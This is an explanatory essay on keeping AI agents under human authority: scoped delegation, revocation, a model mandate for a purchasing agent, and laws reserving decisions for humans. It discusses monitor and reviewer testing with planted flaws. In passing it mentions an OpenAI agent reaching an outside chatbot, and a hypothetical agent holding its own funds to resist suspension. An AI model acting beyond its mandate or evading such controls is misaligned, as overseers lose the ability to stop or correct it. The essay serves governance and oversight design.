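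A signature proves who granted a permission, but not that the agent used it well. Restrictions can also get lost between the user's decision and the service that carries it out. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the software turns this into a general permission to send email. The mail service can then check the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. To prevent this, the service has to receive the permitted recipient's name and the permitted content along with the credential, or another program has to check both before the message reaches the service.

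### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

A log helps only if someone reads it and the agent can't change it. The log should show what the agent did, under which permission and on whose behalf. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department, and listing them all in a central register. Without a register, a company that wants to suspend its agents may not know how many it has.

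The effect of a suspension depends on how far each action has gone. Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing access to a database stops the agent from reading it again but leaves the agent with whatever it has already copied. If the agent has submitted an order, the company needs the supplier's help to cancel it, and once information has reached an outsider, nobody can recall it. If the connection failed before the supplier confirmed an order, withdrawing permission prevents a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded.

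Restoring an earlier state can also erase legitimate work. Suppose an agent corrupts 200 supplier records at noon and an engineer restores the copy from midnight. This corrects the records but erases every legitimate change that staff made during the morning. Staff can re-enter those changes if the log recorded them in enough detail. A company that relies on restoration should therefore test the log and the backup together.

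### When one agent delegates to another

An agent with a large task may pass parts of it to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, argues that each agent should pass on only the access the smaller task requires. For example, an agent that can read a whole customer database might let a second agent read only the addresses, so that a fault in the second agent exposes nothing else. Cryptographic credentials can enforce this by preventing each further delegation from widening the permissions. Tomašev and colleagues would also restrict which permissions an agent may grant, since an agent can be good at its own work but a poor judge of other agents.

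Narrowing each agent's permissions doesn't keep a group of agents within a shared limit. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent with authority to buy one item asks two others to find it and lets each of them buy one. Both stay within their own limits, and the user ends up with two items. To prevent this, the agents need a common record in which one of them reserves the purchase before making it. Checking the record and reserving the purchase must be a single step, or both agents could find it unreserved and go ahead.

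Retries cause a similar problem. A shop can recognise a repeated order if it carries the same reference number, but an agent that gets no reply may order from a different shop, which wouldn't know about the first order. The safest rule is to treat an unconfirmed order as money spent until someone finds out what happened to it. *Provable Authority* proposes a similar reservation system, in which agents and employees draw their authority from the same company record.

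A withdrawal of permission has to reach every agent in the delegation chain. Tomašev and colleagues want software to cancel permissions along the chain when it detects suspicious behaviour. This is harder when several principals share an agent. VERA, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, lets a shared agent keep its access as long as another valid authorisation leads to it. That protects the other principals, but the one who withdraws can't assume that the agent has stopped running.

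Supervision also weakens as a chain of delegation grows longer. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A may have no right to inspect C's work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B monitor C and send A a signed report, while a trusted outsider certifies B's monitoring. If each agent in a chain reports 90 per cent of the faults below it, the person at the top learns of about 73 per cent after three links. A company can avoid much of this loss by keeping chains short.

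### Two complete designs

Singapore's framework and DeepMind's proposal combine most of these limits, but for different settings. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the framework at Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, and it has four parts:

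1. Before deployment, the organisation chooses suitable tasks and limits the agent's tools, data and freedom to plan. The agent's permissions should not exceed those of the person who authorises it.
2. The organisation makes particular people accountable and decides which actions need approval. If the approvers can't be reached, the software should refuse the action. Managers also check whether reviewers approve too quickly or almost never object.
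3. Engineers build the controls, test them, introduce the agent gradually and monitor it.
4. Users learn what the agent can do and what they remain responsible for, and they keep up the skills they would need without it.

Tomašev and colleagues design for a future market in which agents and people hire one another. Their five requirements are continuous assessment of whoever does the work, the ability to change plans midway, transparency, large-scale coordination, and resilience when parts of the system fail. A delegator first breaks a task into pieces small enough that someone can verify each result. Agents or people then bid for the pieces. A contract sets the tests, progress reports and penalties. It also protects the party doing the work, for example with compensation if the delegator cancels. Low-risk tasks can run on standing permissions. For high-risk tasks, the agent gets access only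 when it needs it and only until the task ends. Payment follows once the work has passed its tests.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that for small, safe tasks, all this negotiating and checking could cost more than the task is worth. Their design also assumes a good deal of infrastructure, including markets, certificates and reliable records of past performance. *AESP* (2026) turns part of the design into a payment protocol with eight fixed policy checks and a queue for human review.

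The designs differ most over how an agent gains authority. IMDA recommends that authorisations be non-transferable by default, with a set procedure for granting more. Under DeepMind's proposal, agents with a strong reputation work under looser limits and can lose access if their reputation suddenly falls. Automatic withdrawal is attractive, but automatic expansion is riskier. A good record on easy tasks is weak evidence about hard ones, and an agent could end up with wide powers that no person decided to give it. A company could let software reduce an agent's authority but leave every increase to a person.

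### Limits on the organisation

Zheng and colleagues treat changing an authorisation rule as an action that itself requires authority. It belongs on a list of *reserved decisions*, which only named people may make. At Bank of Singapore, for example, agents draft memos on the sources of a client's wealth, but they may not decide whether to accept the client or offer credit. An AI developer's list might include releasing a model, widening its agents' access and switching off a monitor. OpenAI has described the decisions its people make but has not promised that people will keep making them. A list would bind a company more firmly if changing it required a board vote. Reserved decisions are delayed when the named people are busy, so each of them needs a deputy.

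The people who build a system shouldn't be the only ones who judge whether it is ready, because they have spent months working on it and may miss faults they built in. PwC Singapore divides these roles for a set of agents that draft reports. One person answers for whether the use is appropriate, a technology risk team assesses it, another team builds and monitors the agents, and specialists approve each report. IMDA describes the risk team's role as advisory. For a system that could do serious harm, such a team would also need the power to refuse a release and a manager with no stake in the launch date.

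An organisation can withdraw an agent quickly only if it has another way to do the work. Dayos replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licences, but it gave up a system it could have gone back to. Keeping staff practised at doing the work themselves costs money every month and brings no visible return until the agent fails. Managers will be tempted to cut this spending, so it needs its own budget.

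AI companies also need outsiders who can see what happens inside them. An *embedded evaluator* works within a company for an extended period, with access to internal models, records and staff, but answers to another organisation. METR's work with Anthropic's internal data came close to this, but Anthropic could redact the report and METR had no power to stop anything.

An evaluator would be a stronger check if she had a standing right to see incident reports, if the company could remove only narrowly defined secrets from her findings, and if someone else funded her work. The company could also commit not to release a model until the evaluator had reported. It would still make the final decision, but only after hearing from someone with no stake in the launch. These arrangements take staff time and put some trade secrets at risk. An evaluator who stays for years may also grow too close to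 the people she assesses, which is a reason to rotate the job.

### A mandate for a purchasing agent

Suppose the retailer from the refund example wants an agent to buy its packaging, labels and cleaning supplies. The retailer places about 80 such orders a month, averaging $450 each. The agent's mandate might read as follows.

1. **Responsibility.** The head of purchasing answers for the agent, and her deputy does so in her absence. The agent has its own account and never uses an employee's.
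2. **Purpose.** The agent keeps between two and six weeks' stock of listed items. It may order only from twelve named suppliers.
3. **Sums.** The agent may spend up to $1,000 on an order, $4,000 in any 24 hours and $40,000 in any 30 days, including tax and delivery. Orders to one supplier within 24 hours count as a single order. Unconfirmed orders count as spent.
4. **Approval.** A buyer must approve any order between $1,000 and $4,000, any price more than 15 per cent above the last one paid, and any goods the supplier won't take back. Approved orders count towards the totals. If no buyer answers, the agent doesn't order.
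5. **Reserved decisions.** Only people may add a supplier, change bank details, pay in advance, sign a contract for more than one delivery, order anything above $4,000 or change this mandate.
6. **Emergency exception.** If an item has less than three days' stock, the warehouse manager may release an extra $3,000 for it, on top of the totals. This permission lapses after 48 hours, and the manager may give it twice in any 30 days.
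7. **Other agents.** The agent may use one price-comparison agent, which can read suppliers' catalogues. That agent can't spend money, see stock records or bring in further agents.
8. **Records.** The payment service logs every order, refusal and approval where neither agent can alter them. A buyer reads the log each working morning and compares 20 random orders a month with what arrived.
9. **Expiry.** The mandate ends after 90 days unless the heads of purchasing and finance both sign a new one.
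10. **Suspension.** Any buyer, the warehouse manager or anyone in finance may suspend the agent alone. The payment service suspends it after three attempts in a day to go outside the mandate. Only the heads of purchasing and finance, acting together, may restart it.

The withdrawal plan sets out who does what after a suspension.

| When | Action |
|---|---|
| Within 15 minutes | An engineer cancels both agents' credentials, and the payment service refuses new orders. |
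| Within two hours | A buyer lists all open orders and asks the suppliers which ones they have received. |
| The same day | The buyer cancels unwanted orders. The money stays reserved until the supplier confirms. |
| The next working day | Two trained buyers take over with a standard reorder list. At 15 minutes an order, this takes them about 20 hours a month between them. |
| Every three months, as practice | The buyers do the ordering for a week without the agent, which takes about five hours. |

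The caps and the daily reading of the log work together. Without anyone's approval, a faulty agent could spend at most

*$4,000 × days until someone notices, up to $40,000*

If someone checks the log every working morning, the amount can reach $4,000 between checks on most days and $12,000 over a weekend. Without those checks, the agent could reach the full $40,000 in ten days.

These sums cover only the agent's mistaken purchases. Caps and approvals do not help when the agent fails to order, and a week without boxes could cost the retailer far more than a surplus of tape. The warehouse's own stock software should therefore alert a buyer whenever an item falls below five days' supply, whether or not the agent has reported a problem.

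## What does the law reserve for humans?

The retailer can write its purchasing agent's mandate however it likes, because it is spending its own money. Lawmakers intervene mostly when a delegated decision affects someone else, such as a borrower, an employee or a person in the path of a weapon. They have tried several techniques, which require quite different things of the human involved.

| Technique | Example | What a human has to do | Status |
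|---|---|---|---|
| A right against automated decisions | Article 22 of the EU's data protection law | Take a real part in decisions with serious effects, unless an exception applies | In force since 2018 |
| A duty of oversight | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | Applies from December 2027 |
| A ban on automating one act | California's SB 947 | Verify a system's case for firing or disciplining a worker | Passed the legislature in 2026, with a planned start in July 2027 |
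| A policy on force | US Directive 3000.09 | Exercise "appropriate levels" of judgement over the use of force | Department policy since 2012 |
| A denial of legal status | Utah's law of 2024 | Hold any property and contracts that an AI system deals with | In force |
| A promise by companies | The White House accord | Run internal controls and hire auditors | Voluntary |

### A right against solely automated decisions

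Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone credit is a typical example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules.

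European regulators say in their guidance that having an employee click "approve" isn't enough to keep a decision from being "solely" automated, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. An Amsterdam appeals court took a similar view in 2023, when drivers challenged Uber for deactivating their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that this review was little more than a symbolic act.

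In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), also from 2023, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide how the law applies when one company calculates a score and another uses it to make a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that the decision was the bank's. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the court ruled otherwise, neither company would have had to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA said it hadn't made the decision and the bank didn't know how the score had been calculated.

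The judgment comes close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction, because it depends on who has real authority, even when the bank has formal authority. It could also apply to the recruiter's 390 unread applications, since those rejections look solely automated however carefully she treats the shortlist. It is less clear how strongly someone must draw on a score before the rule applies. A bank that follows the score 99 per cent of the time is an easy case, but it is harder to say whether the rule covers a bank that follows it 70 per cent of the time.

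In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The change would replace a person's right not to be subject to an automated decision with rules on when organisations may automate decisions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes this as a move away from a general ban. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects to the proposal largely because of that shift.

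The proposal's effect on contracts may matter more in practice. Today, a lender whose staff could assess a loan by hand has trouble arguing that it needs to automate the decision. Under the proposal, it wouldn't matter that a human could have decided. An early draft from the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, appeared to leave Article 22 unchanged, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By June, a compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) described Article 22 as a right again but included the change on contracts.

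None of this is law yet. Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). A joint draft from two of Parliament's committees largely keeps an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

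### A duty to keep someone in charge

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to systems that the EU classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. It covers systems that only advise, which Article 22 of the GDPR often does not. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop it. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

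These duties were due to start in August 2026. Technical standards on how to comply were late, and the EU postponed the start to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The EU adopted that change on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026). Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover.

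Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person be *able* to overrule the system. It doesn't require her to form her own judgement, which a regulator would find hard to inspect. An inspector can check that a stop button works and that a recruiter using the system attended a course. To find out whether the recruiter forms her own judgement, the inspector would need an experiment like those psychologists run, with known errors placed in the system's output to see whether she catches them.

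The AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person would miss a false match one time in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it one time in 25. But if both see the system's answer first and trust it for the same reason, the second check gives much less protection.

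### A ban on automating one act

California's legislature took a narrower approach with SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026. Under the bill, employers could not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline a worker. If they used one to help make such a decision, a human would have to oversee and verify it, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, a release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), published on 3 September while the bill was with Governor Gavin Newsom, the duties of review and notice apply when an employer relies "primarily" on the system. The article gives 1 July 2027 as the start date if Newsom signed the bill.

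Many cases could depend on whether software merely assisted a decision or was its primary basis. Suppose a warehouse manager dismisses a packer because of a low productivity score and a poor attendance record. If one program produced the score and another the record, the employer might argue that it relied primarily on neither, even if everything the manager knew about the packer came from software.

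The bill's wording on verification matters just as much. *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* promised "independent verification", but the senator's office mentions only "verification" in its release on the bill's passage. A manager who checks that the score matches the dashboard has verified it in a sense, but asking whether a broken scanner explains the score would do more to protect the packer.

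Workers are well placed to enforce such a rule if they know that a system was involved. The bill would give them a right to find out and to ask for the data behind the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), reprinted by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Without that right, a dismissed worker would have little reason to suspect there was anything to challenge.

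### Weapons

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon. The directive therefore doesn't require a human to approve each strike, although many people read it that way.

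The directive relies mostly on review by senior officials, who must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Some defensive systems are exempt, including operator-supervised ones that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles, because a person might have only seconds to respond. The department can rewrite the directive, and nobody outside the department can enforce it. This is partly why Anthropic's contractual ban on fully autonomous weapons mattered in its dispute with the Pentagon.

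The rule for nuclear weapons is clearer, but the means of enforcing it are weaker. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and doesn't define control, and neither country can inspect the other's command systems. A president would also have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. If software had classified the warning, it would hold much of the real authority over the response.

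Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a convention on conventional weapons. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the General Assembly for further talks and three voted against. The Geneva group had until the end of 2026 to propose elements of an agreement, and its working drafts refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group decides by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty or insist on wording as flexible as the Pentagon's.

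### Why it matters that software isn't a person

A *legal person* can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Companies are legal persons, but AI systems aren't. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a similar law in 2022, and North Dakota did in 2023. All three laws also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment from personhood.

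These laws don't stop software from making deals. Nearly every US state has adopted a model law under which two programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed it. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs. When the retailer's purchasing agent orders boxes, the retailer owns them and has to pay for them.

With legal personhood, the agent could keep some power after the retailer stopped using it. Suppose the agent could own money and had earned $50,000 by advising other shops. The retailer could cancel the agent's access to the company account but could not take its savings. The agent could use them to rent computing from another firm, pay people to work for it and hire a lawyer to contest its suspension. It would then hold power that no principal could withdraw. Bryson and others say this cannot happen while people own the machines.

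Supporters of some form of legal personhood for robots point out that it could give victims someone to sue. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. But a robot can pay only what someone has put in its account. If a manufacturer gave it $10,000 and it caused $1 million of harm, the victim could not recover the other $990,000 from it unless the law also required insurance. Requiring the manufacturer to carry insurance would protect the victim without making the robot a person.

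Denying AI systems legal personhood is easy to enforce, because a court can refuse to recognise a system as an owner. But it doesn't prevent a human owner from following a system's instructions on every purchase. Company law may also have a gap. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that someone could found a limited liability company, write an agreement that puts software in charge of it, and then leave it with no human members. The software would then direct a company that is itself a legal person. Other scholars doubt that courts would let such a company continue.

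### Rules for the AI companies

None of these rules requires humans to make the most important decisions inside an AI company, such as whether to start a large training run. Illinois lawmakers turned to audits of AI developers in SB 315. An audit can show whether a company follows a written standard, but if the standard doesn't reserve any decisions for people, a company could pass after delegating all of them to AI.

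The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also relies on auditors. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but no court could enforce it.

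Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws mostly don't require companies to disclose how much of their research they have handed to AI agents. Their proposal, which no government has adopted, is for a task force at the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to write a disclosure standard quickly. Companies would report to the government, publicly or confidentially, and independent assessors would check the reports.

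| Question | What a company would report |
|---|---|
| Do reviewers catch faults? | The share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the people |
| How fast does it react? | The time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to a remedy |
| How independently do agents work? | The automation level for each kind of task, marking any line of research in which agents lead every task |
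| What can agents use without asking? | The computing power they can allocate themselves, and their access to training runs and tests |
| Which decisions stay with people? | A list of decisions that agents may not authorise |
| Do people judge for themselves? | The share of planted bad proposals that the human approvers reject |
| Do the limits hold? | An account of any reserved decision that an agent made anyway |

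The first measure covers the whole review process, which can be much less reliable than any single stage. Suppose testers plant 200 flaws, monitors flag 180 of them, and human reviewers recognise 135 of those as real problems. The monitors have detected 90 per cent of the flaws, but if nobody catches the other 65, the company has detected only 67.5 per cent. Regulators in other fields already use such tests. The US Transportation Security Administration inserts images of fictitious weapons into screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to test samples whose results the regulator already knows.

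The second measure would have been about two hours and 48 minutes for the OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot in September. Pistillo and colleagues think this measure could also warn governments. If a surge of flags makes the time longer, the company's reviewers may be losing track of an incident. Two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give cabinet secretaries emergency powers to act on such information.

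The proposal by Pistillo and colleagues deals more directly than any of the laws with the difference between a person being present and a person deciding. They cite a trial in which people whose AI agent had secretly been told to favour one option chose that option 86 per cent of the time. They would therefore test the executives who approve training runs and releases, by planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the executives reject. A company's list of decisions reserved for humans would mean little if those executives approved nearly everything.

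The tests have weaknesses. Reviewers who suspect they are being tested pay more attention, so the results would probably make the company look better than it is. A laboratory might also approve only a handful of very large training runs a year, too few to hide many fake proposals among them. Disclosure doesn't oblige a company to keep any decision in human hands, so a company could fully comply by reporting an empty list. Independent checking could fail too. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, ended up without a planned check on how much computing the company devotes to safety.

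### The case against these rules

Newsom vetoed an earlier No Robo Bosses Act in October 2025. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, he accepted that automated tools at work carry growing risks but thought the bill was too broad, duplicated existing rules and could harm California's businesses. Employers in several states would have to keep separate procedures for each state, and small employers might give up useful software.

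Human review can also make decisions worse. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people who were worse than the AI at a task tended to make the results less accurate when they made the final decision. Suppose a benefits agency handles 10,000 applications a month with software that gets 400 of them wrong. If reviewers correct 100 of those mistakes but overturn 150 sound decisions, the number of errors rises to 450. At 15 minutes a case, the reviews would also take 2,500 hours a month, the work of about 17 full-time employees, and applicants would wait longer for their money.

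The UK has accepted part of this argument. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions by automated means, as long as they tell the person affected and let her contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act also defines a decision as "solely" automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement".

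Review on request takes much less staff time. If 3 per cent of the agency's applicants asked for a review and each case took an hour, the total would be 300 hours a month, and staff would have time to look beyond the system's summary. But people have to know that something is wrong and feel able to complain. Robodebt relied on recipients to find the errors, and many couldn't. An agency could reduce this problem by also reviewing a random sample of uncontested cases and publishing its software's error rates.

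The accuracy of software is a weaker objection to requiring a human decision when the law protects something other than accuracy. A worker facing dismissal may want a person to hear her explanation even if the software is usually right, and a country may want its leaders to be accountable for a nuclear launch whatever the machine advises. In both cases the human needs time, information and the power to refuse, but most of these rules can verify only a signature.
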